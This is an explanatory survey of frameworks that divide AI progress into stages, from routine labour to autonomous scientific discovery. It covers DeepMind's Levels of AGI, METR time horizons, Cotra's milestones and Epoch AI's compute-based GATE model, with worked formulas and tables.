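# Stages of AI progress from routine labour to autonomous scientific discovery, and the compute, energy and data they require

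## Stages, inflection points and the resources behind them

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, often divide progress into stages. A typical series begins with the automation of routine labour, moves through skilled office work and the professions, and ends with AI that makes scientific discoveries on its own. Stages help because AGI is hard to date when people disagree about what would count as AGI. A forecaster can attach a year or a price to a narrower milestone, such as AI that can do a month of programming work.

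### The claims behind a series of stages

Anyone who divides AI progress into stages makes three claims: capabilities arrive in a certain order, a test can distinguish each stage from the one before it, and each stage needs a certain amount of computing power, electricity or data. Forecasters tend to present these claims together, but any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot laboratory from 2009 that studied yeast genes. Adam's software represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would discriminate between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis as results came in. According to King, Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, thirteen years before the release of ChatGPT. A forecast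 that puts all clerical work before any scientific discovery is therefore already wrong. Adam is a narrow counterexample, since it worked only in one highly structured area of biology. A defender of the sequence can reply that the last stage means science in general, but must then define how general a system has to be to reach it.

Tests may also fail to show when each stage arrives, even if the stages come in the predicted order. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks can establish performance on narrow tasks, but that the broad, real-world capabilities of most concern may be hard to test in a laboratory.

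The same review declines to define stages by the amount of compute (computing power) that goes into a model. Compute is easier to observe than ability, but the same amount can produce systems of different ability, and developers often keep the figures secret. Resource requirements also do not imply the order in which abilities will arrive. An engineer might know roughly how much compute a theorem-proving system needs without knowing whether it will arrive before or after a robot that can clean a hotel room.

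### Measuring tasks and resources

Much of the current evidence about AI progress comes as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, devised the measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks. The shortest examples take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. At the long end, a person needs about eight hours to speed up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips. The researchers then gave AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form the curve is

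p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its horizon does not mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. The horizon is based on how long a person would take, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The person used for comparison is someone new to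 the project, such as a freelancer, who will be slower than a colleague who knows the code. In May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP is a billion billion billion of these operations. Training compute is the operations used to build a model, and inference compute is the operations used to run it afterwards. If a company's chatbot answers twice as many questions as last month, with answers of the same length, its inference compute doubles and its training compute stays the same.

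Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the compute needed to train a model to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI. Better algorithms therefore have the same effect as more hardware, and effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. The report estimates that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

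A resource threshold, the amount of compute, electricity or data that a stage supposedly needs, will therefore change over time if a forecaster states it in dollars or raw FLOP. Genewein and colleagues describe a case where the compute cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, a rate they consider conservative. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

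A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. If, for illustration, error were proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is training compute, ten times the compute would reduce error to 79% of its original value, and a thousand times would halve it.

The same formula illustrates diminishing returns, where each equal gain takes more of an input than the last. Cutting the error by a quarter takes about 18 times the original compute, and cutting it in half takes 1,024 times. The implications for stages are less clear, because a small fall in error might or might not bring a new skill. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

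Data efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. A model that matches another's exam score after training on a tenth of the text is ten times as data-efficient. It may not cost less to train, because training repeatedly on the same text saves data but uses more compute.

### Three meanings of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way. Writers on AI use the term more loosely, for three kinds of event.

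Forecasters who speak of an inflection point often mean that AI reaches some level of capability. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Horizons have grown faster since, so the milestone may well come sooner. The projection extends a trend of steady doubling, so AI reaches month-long tasks without any change in the doubling rate. A forecaster who calls that milestone an inflection point is therefore naming only a level of capability.

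Other writers use "inflection point" to mean a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several candidate curves on four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of them, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have seen the same speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, according to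 Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Claims about the rate of AI progress require a kind of measurement that claims about its level can do without. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is speeding up without an interval scale, on which each extra unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. No such scale of AI capability exists. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows how much this can matter. Refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A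 model family moving through the 2-to-30-minute range will appear to surge even if the underlying improvement is constant.

Finally, an inflection point can mean a change in AI's economic effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tracks the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Todd attributes this acceleration largely to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, without either company needing to grow faster. Revenue is also only a rough guide to what AI does for paying customers.

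Economic effects can trail capability by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, so the lag for AI could be much shorter. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 still forecast a gap. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to put the machines to use. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

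### Two kinds of menial labour

Stage models usually start with "menial labour", which covers two kinds of job. Routine physical work consists of repetitive manual tasks such as picking, packing and cleaning. Routine clerical work consists of repetitive tasks on a computer or telephone, such as data entry and simple customer service. People group the two because both are low-paid and need little formal training, but the obstacles to automating them with AI differ.

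Physical work needs a machine that can see, grip and move, and somebody has to build, install and maintain every copy of it. Growth in compute does not determine when that will happen. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts for this reason, noting that the form and number of AI's interfaces with the world will matter a great deal alongside compute. In January, METR (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. By comparison, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks, with a margin of error from under two hours to more than twenty.

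Clerical work needs no physical body, and a system that can do it in one office can be running in thousands of others within weeks. One obstacle is that models have had trouble using a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond programming and found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a screen than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, a model that can handle an hour of programming can handle roughly a minute of clicking through forms. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the ratio may no longer hold, but it shows that work that is easy for a clerk can be hard for a model that writes good code.

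Reliability is the other obstacle. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a horizon defined by 50% success is a poor guide to those tasks. A system that gets nine in ten payroll entries right may save the office very little if someone has to check every entry by hand.

### Four grades of scientific work

The phrase "AI does science" covers an even wider range. Existing scales of scientific autonomy differ more in their number of levels than in their underlying idea, which is to grade systems by what people still have to do. Four grades are enough for most purposes. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalents on King's proposed six-level scale.

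| Grade | What the AI does | What people do | King's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Performs tasks on request, such as searching the literature or analysing data | Frame the question, direct the work, draw the conclusions | 0 to 2 |
| AI solves a problem people chose | Finds and tests possible answers within set limits | Choose the problem and the limits of the search | 3 |
| AI runs a project under direction | Poses subsidiary questions, designs and carries out the studies, reports the results | Set broad goals, budgets and points of review | 4 |
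| AI chooses its own questions | Identifies important problems, invents methods and establishes new results | Nothing in the process of discovery itself | 5 |

Only the bottom row of the table is autonomous scientific discovery in the full sense. The grades measure independence, not merit. King points out that a system at level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 produces trivial or mistaken work. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 an AI-built proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Mathematicians had posed that question long before, so the proof belongs in the second row, alongside far more modest results.

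A grade also describes how people and software work together, so the same model can receive different grades in different settings. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) notes that a language model can be an assistant in one setting and part of an automated research pipeline in another. Some arrangements can be hard to grade. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes systems that run a series of experiments and then hand control back to the scientist who supplied the hypothesis, which is more than a tool usually does but falls short of solving the problem. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also considers who accepts the result. On its scale, a system that carries out every step of a study still counts as "human-verified" if a person decides whether the finding stands.

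The step from running a project to choosing one may be the hardest to automate, because it is difficult to score how good a research question is. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics, but the value of a research direction can take years to emerge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The test covered only one task, marked by one group of specialists, but it bears directly on the skill that separates the last two grades.

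### Four views of where the lines fall

Forecasters take four main views of the stages. Some define them by how well a system performs and how much it can do without supervision. Others give each stage a threshold in effective compute and estimate its date from trends in hardware, spending and algorithms. A third group treats the automation of AI research as the decisive stage, because AI that improves AI could bring all the later stages forward. A fourth group denies that any fixed sequence leads from routine labour to science, and expects AI to master some expert work while still failing at simple jobs.

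## View one: stages are levels of performance and autonomy

On the first view, a stage is a level of ability. Anyone with suitable tests can check whether a system has reached it without knowing how much compute went into the system. Unlike a threshold in FLOP, a stage defined as "does what a median accountant does" also doesn't have to be redefined if algorithms improve faster than expected.

Carmakers and regulators share a numbered set of levels of driving automation, so a legislature can write rules for cars that need no driver before anyone knows when such cars will go on sale. Researchers at Google DeepMind used those levels as a model for a similar set covering AI in general.

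### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a better one. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should require both breadth and skill. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but should not require physical ones. The ability to do a job should be enough, even if no employer uses the system for it. Test tasks should resemble those people value in real life, and the definition should include several levels on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

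These principles led to a grid with six rows for performance and two columns for breadth. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals |
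| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

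The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. A narrow system has to reach the threshold on one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general system on most non-physical tasks. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays in 2023, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging as a general system because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics.

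A system's level can depend on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks and reaches at least the 90th percentile on 85 of them and at least the 50th on 97. It is an Expert AGI if a level requires 80% of the tasks, but only a Competent AGI if it requires 95%. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, and leave both the figure and the list of tasks to later research.

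Systems must reach percentile-based levels in order, because a system at the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th. This is a weaker claim about sequence than most stage models make. Morris and colleagues do not predict which abilities will come first or how long each level will last, though they suggest that a system able to learn new skills might pass through the later levels faster.

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy, based on how people and AI share the work. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 AI is a tool for the mundane parts of a task that a person controls, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when asked. At level 3 people and AI collaborate as equals. At level 4 the AI leads as an expert while people give guidance or do some parts, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. They expect that AI will probably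 need to be an Expert AGI before it can lead, and an Exceptional one before it can work alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels practical but not compulsory. For example, a driving examiner will want the automation in a candidate's car switched off, even if the car can drive itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from ability more sharply. The 2025 paper describes how a developer could set up the same agent, with the same model, tools and request, at each of five levels defined by the user's role. A forecaster who sees AI products becoming more autonomous may therefore be seeing a change in what companies allow, with no change in what the models can do. Leaving an agent unsupervised also does not bring it to DeepMind's level 5, which assumes that the agent will behave as intended and consult a person when necessary.

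### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI combined ability and autonomy in a five-level scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. Level 1 is chatbots, which can hold a conversation. Level 2 is reasoners, which can solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. Level 3 is agents, which can act on a user's behalf for several days. Level 4 is innovators, which can help to invent things, and level 5 is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's executives told staff at the time that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2.

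The names are easier to remember than percentiles, but each describes a different kind of activity, so their order is a forecast that could be wrong. A system might find a useful new algorithm in an afternoon but still be unable to manage a week of errands. The descriptions are also broad, since "organisation" covers both a village bakery and a carmaker. OpenAI has since set itself the narrower goals of building an AI research intern and then a full AI researcher.

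### Two attempts at measurement

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on about a century of test results. They chose ten broad domains from the theory and adapted psychologists' tests of people to assess them. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 meets their definition of AGI.

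| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

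The totals were useful evidence of how fast AI improved between 2023 and 2025, and of where it did not improve at all. They no longer show how far AI is from the target, because developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5. A new score would also miss much of AI's recent progress in mathematics. The mathematics domain stops at calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks in it, so the theorems that AI proved in 2026 would not raise the score.

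A high total score can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet it could not remember a client's preferences from one week to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that the score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out specialised job skills and physical skills.

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a system separately on ten faculties instead of giving it one total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An evaluator would test the system on private tasks for each faculty, so that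 it could not have seen the answers in training. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the evaluator would report the share of people the system beat on each faculty.

This sample would represent all adults with at least a secondary education, who are easier to outperform than the skilled adults used for comparison in Levels of AGI. A system could translate better than half of these adults, many of whom speak only one language, and still be far worse than the median translator. So a system at the 50th percentile in a cognitive profile is not necessarily Competent on the older scale.

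The framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues drew profiles only for hypothetical systems, three in all, and found large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, measures AI by what would happen to an industry if everyone in it stopped work. Cotra set out three milestones in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits. Let Y(h, a) be an industry's output when people supply an amount of work h and machines an amount a. Then the industry reaches

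- **adequacy** when Y(0, a) > 0, so that machines alone can produce something, however little;
- **parity** when Y(0, a) > Y(h, 0), so that losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people;
- **supremacy** when Y(0, a) > Y(h, a), so that output would rise if the people left.

Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only hold a computer back. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because yields would fall to zero without people, even though they would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines. An industry that depends so heavily on machines could go from adequacy to parity quickly. If farmers without machines could produce 10% of today's harvest, machines that produced 11% by themselves would be past parity.

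Cotra applies the three milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers and power plants, making six milestones in all. Cotra thought AI research was close to the adequacy milestone but had probably not reached it, and expected that AI agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks. Cotra also uses a stricter milestone, the "full automation" of AI research, reached when losing every technical employee would slow the leading company by less than 25%.

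These definitions account for skills that any list of test tasks might omit, because an industry's output will fall if it depends on a skill the AI lacks. However, nobody will run the experiment. Cotra accepts that adequacy in AI research could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. The production milestones also depend on how many robots exist, whereas the levels defined by Morris and colleagues depend only on ability.

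Some people doubt that AI will ever reach the production milestones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks AI that could sustain and expand itself without people is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never exist.

### One system on six scales

A hypothetical system can prove major theorems but cannot reliably tidy a room. It does most desk work about as well as a median professional. Mathematicians choose the theorems, then let the system lead the search for a proof.

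| Scale | Effect of the theorems | Effect of the untidy room | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman at one task | None, since tidying is physical | Competent AGI |
| DeepMind's autonomy scale | Level 4 in mathematics | Level 0 in housework | A different level for each use |
| OpenAI's five levels | Innovator | Unclear, since "agent" may or may not include physical work | Level 4, perhaps without completing level 3 |
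| Ten-domain score | 10 points at most | None | Depends on the other nine domains |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Very high in problem solving | May lower generation, which includes motor control | No single level |
| Cotra's milestones | Matter only if they help AI research | Holds back AI production | Possibly adequate in research, not in production |

The scales differ most on tidying the room. Under Levels of AGI and the ten-domain score, a failure counts against the system only if the cause is cognitive, for instance if it can't tell a sock from a dishcloth or plan which things to put away first, and not if the robot's hands are clumsy. For AI production the cause hardly matters, because somebody or something has to repair the power plant. A company could therefore be right that it had built an AGI even if the system could not keep its own servers running.

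They also weight the theorems very differently. Proving one of the theorems could move a system from OpenAI's level 2 to level 4 without adding anything to its ten-domain score.

### Can one level describe uneven ability?

Critics of levels object that AI is too uneven for a single label. A model can be an expert at one task and fail at another that most people find easy, which researchers call jaggedness. The two-column grid makes this problem worse by treating breadth as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid on these grounds and instead proposed five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

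Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, answer that a level describes the floor of a system's general ability, and that evaluators should report the peaks separately. For each task they calculate

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. To stop one extraordinary result from dominating, they limit z to a range such as −3 to 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between them.

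Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had z values of 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on visual puzzles, so its jaggedness, J, was 1.5. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was better at both tasks and less uneven, with z values of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91. If the theorem-prover scored 3 on mathematics and −3 on tidying, its average would be exactly at the human level, but its J would be the highest possible.

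This reply keeps the label meaningful but changes the definition. The 2023 definition let a system fail some tasks as long as it reached a threshold on most, while a strict floor allows no failures. The reply also makes the label less useful for forecasting because, as Morris and colleagues accept, systems with high peaks in the right places could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. They still expect the floor to matter, because a system with very poor memory or planning is unlikely to have much effect however good it is at mathematics. They also suggest that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who can fill in the gaps, while smoother ones could replace workers rapidly once they become cheap enough. This hypothesis is testable, and if it holds, forecasters would have a reason to track J alongside the level.

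### The 2026 audit of AGI definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of AGI definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under ranked levels of capability, psychological tests and measures of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and a sixth position did not treat AGI as a yes-or-no matter. Aguilera Briones concludes that DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain score and tests of learning efficiency measure three different quantities, rather than giving rival estimates of one.

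The audit is limited because one person, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Its sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for the systems of late 2026, but the conclusion that the definitions measure different things does not depend on those dates. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition and who profits from it, which is a fair question to put to DeepMind and OpenAI.

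Both groups had partly answered the charge of inconsistency in advance. Morris and colleagues designed their levels to accommodate competing definitions. The researchers match most earlier definitions to Competent AGI, but they match the one in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, to Exceptional AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore just have different levels in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that they measure something different from economic definitions, and say they are describing "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

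Agreeing on a definition of AGI would settle only part of the argument. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive, even when they define it in the same way. They disagree about how quickly systems will improve, which they can't work out from a scale of ability alone.

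## View two: each stage has a threshold in effective compute

A second group of forecasters uses effective compute to date the stages, which scales of ability only define. If a kind of work needs a certain amount of effective compute, and the available amount grows at a known rate, they can calculate the year in which AI will be able to do that work. They claim that effective compute is the best single predictor of what AI can do.

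### The case for ranking tasks by compute

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the human brain that handles sight. At the rate chips were improving, closing the gap would take about 40 years, until 2016. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a paper that models AI automation, calls this forecast remarkably accurate. It is only one forecast, and people tend to remember the ones that came true, but Moravec made it decades before anyone knew which algorithms would work.

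Scaling laws are better evidence, because they fit the results of many models, and the gains from scaling up have been hard to match with clever changes to small models.

A model with low error on text may still be unable to do a job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, connect the two by dividing jobs into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the duties in a job description. An economist's duty to "teach theories of economics", for example, includes recalling the theories, preparing slides, working out what a student's question means and noticing puzzled faces. The brain does each of these tasks by some kind of computation, so a machine needs some amount of compute to do the same. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs, which can be very different from how hard the tasks are for a person (Moravec's paradox). Adding two numbers takes a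 computer one FLOP, while walking over rough ground takes a great many.

Korinek and Suh also answer the objection that technology keeps creating new kinds of work. They argue that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, and people did all of these things long before chatbots. The set of atomistic tasks stays the same as jobs change, so AI does not have to master new ones when somebody invents a new profession.

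If all this is right, AI will master tasks in a fixed order as compute grows. The weakest premise is that each task has a definite compute requirement, because a better algorithm can do the same task with less. Effective compute solves this problem only if better algorithms cut every task's requirement by the same factor, which would preserve the order. An algorithm that helped with mathematics but not with cooking would change it.

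### From biological anchors to tasks in compute space

Cotra turned the idea into a detailed forecast in a 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train AI that could transform the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) describe the calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The human brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. Cotra counted each firing as one FLOP, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second, but used a figure ten times higher in several calculations.

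Each anchor is a different estimate of how much learning AI would need. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need roughly the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years, or 10^24 FLOP. If it learned like today's neural networks, it would need far more data and so far more compute. At the top of the range, it would have to repeat evolution, which Cotra measured by the computation in all animal brains throughout history. The anchors run from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, a span of 26 orders of magnitude. Cotra contributed a probability distribution over this span, which a forecaster could compare with the growth of compute.

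The result was still a threshold for a single milestone, and AI that falls short of it may be able to do a large share of the world's work. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" added the period before that milestone. Davidson measured this period by the FLOP gap, the number of orders of magnitude between the compute at which AI begins to affect the economy significantly and the compute at which it can do every task. With a gap of one, AI would go from minor importance to full automation after a tenfold increase in compute, compared with a billionfold increase for a gap of nine.

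Korinek and Suh then ask how tasks might be distributed by the compute they need. They write Φ(i) for the share of tasks that need at most i units of compute, and I for the compute needed by the most demanding task that machines can do at a given time. The automated share is Φ(I), which rises as I grows exponentially.

Whether automation is ever complete depends on the hardest tasks. Korinek and Suh first consider a distribution with no upper limit, in which each tenfold rise in I automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If that fraction were a fifth, ten such rises would still leave 11% of tasks to people, and no amount of compute would automate them all. They also consider a distribution with a maximum, which is plausible because the human brain has finite computing power. In that case, automation is complete once I passes the maximum. Their two main AGI scenarios reach that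 point in 20 years and in five. They assumed these timelines, taking them from the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

### How GATE turns compute into automation

*GATE* combines these ideas in a model of the world economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of that compute goes to training, which determines the tasks AI can do, and the rest goes to inference, which determines how much of each task it does. The extra work raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

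The model places all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, in order of the training compute they need. The share that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + G) / G,

where C is the effective compute of the most capable system, T is the amount needed for every task, G is the FLOP gap, and f₀ is the share automated at the start. The formula applies when C is between T/10^G and T. Below that range f stays at f₀, and above it f is 1.

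By default, T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a central value from Cotra's distribution, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The default for f₀ is 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%. Nobody has counted these tasks, so Epoch AI inferred the 10% partly from the share of the world economy spent on computing and partly from a study of how automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017.

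Inference compute can also widen the range of tasks, because a model that works for longer on a problem can do things it would otherwise fail at. GATE represents this by

C = C_T × x^(1/m),

where C_T is the training compute of the largest model, x is the increase in inference compute for a task, and m is 2 by default. A hundredfold increase in inference therefore has the same effect as ten times the training. Epoch AI limits x to 100,000, so extra inference can stretch a model by a factor of about 316 at most. Beyond that, only a larger training run will do.

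Inference compute mainly supplies what Epoch AI calls "digital workers". The number of workers on a task is the compute available for it in a year divided by the compute one worker uses in a year. The easiest task takes 10^15 FLOP a year per worker, based on early software for reading printed characters. The hardest takes 10^24, based on an estimate of the computation in a human brain. Epoch AI put the world's inference compute at 10^28 FLOP a year at the start of 2025. Given a capable enough model, that would supply about 110 million digital workers for a task 55% of the way along the line, but only 10,000 for the hardest task.

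Training and inference can partly replace each other here too. If a task needs ten times more training than the model has had, each digital worker needs a hundred times more compute to run, so the same compute supports 1.1 million of them instead of 110 million. A company might therefore pass the threshold for a task, show that its AI can do the work, and still have far too little compute to replace the people who do it.

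Under GATE's assumption that tasks complement one another, even abundant digital workers would not raise output in proportion to their number. In one of Epoch AI's examples, unlimited labour for a third of all tasks raises output only 2.25-fold, because the other two-thirds limit it.

### A worked example

If T and f₀ have their default values and the FLOP gap is five orders of magnitude, automation begins to rise at 10^31.5 FLOP, since 36.5 − 5 = 31.5. The remaining 90% of tasks are spread evenly over the gap, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 18 percentage points. At 10^34 FLOP, compute is 2.5 orders of magnitude past the start, and AI can do 10% + 2.5 × 18% = 55% of tasks.

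A gap of five is convenient for illustration. The model's defaults imply a gap of about six, with automation rising from around 10^30.5. Epoch AI considers a range of roughly four to nine plausible. The table shows the share of tasks that AI can do under each.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Gap of 4 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 6 | Gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 10^31.5 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
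| 10^32.5 | 10% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| 10^34 | 44% | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| 10^35.5 | 78% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 10^32.5 FLOP, AI can do six times as many tasks with a gap of nine as with a gap of four. The uncertainty about T matters even more. With a gap of five, AI can do every task at well below 10^34 FLOP if T is 10^33, but can still do only the original 10% at 10^34 FLOP if T is 10^41.

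Between its two ends the function rises steadily, with no step or bend to mark where one stage ends and another begins. A forecaster would have to choose the boundaries arbitrarily, for example by saying that AI has automated routine work when f reaches 30% and professional work when it reaches 60%. Moving a boundary by ten percentage points would change the compute it requires by a factor of 3.6. The corner where automation begins is also arbitrary, because Epoch AI chose this shape for its simplicity and says the model would work with others.

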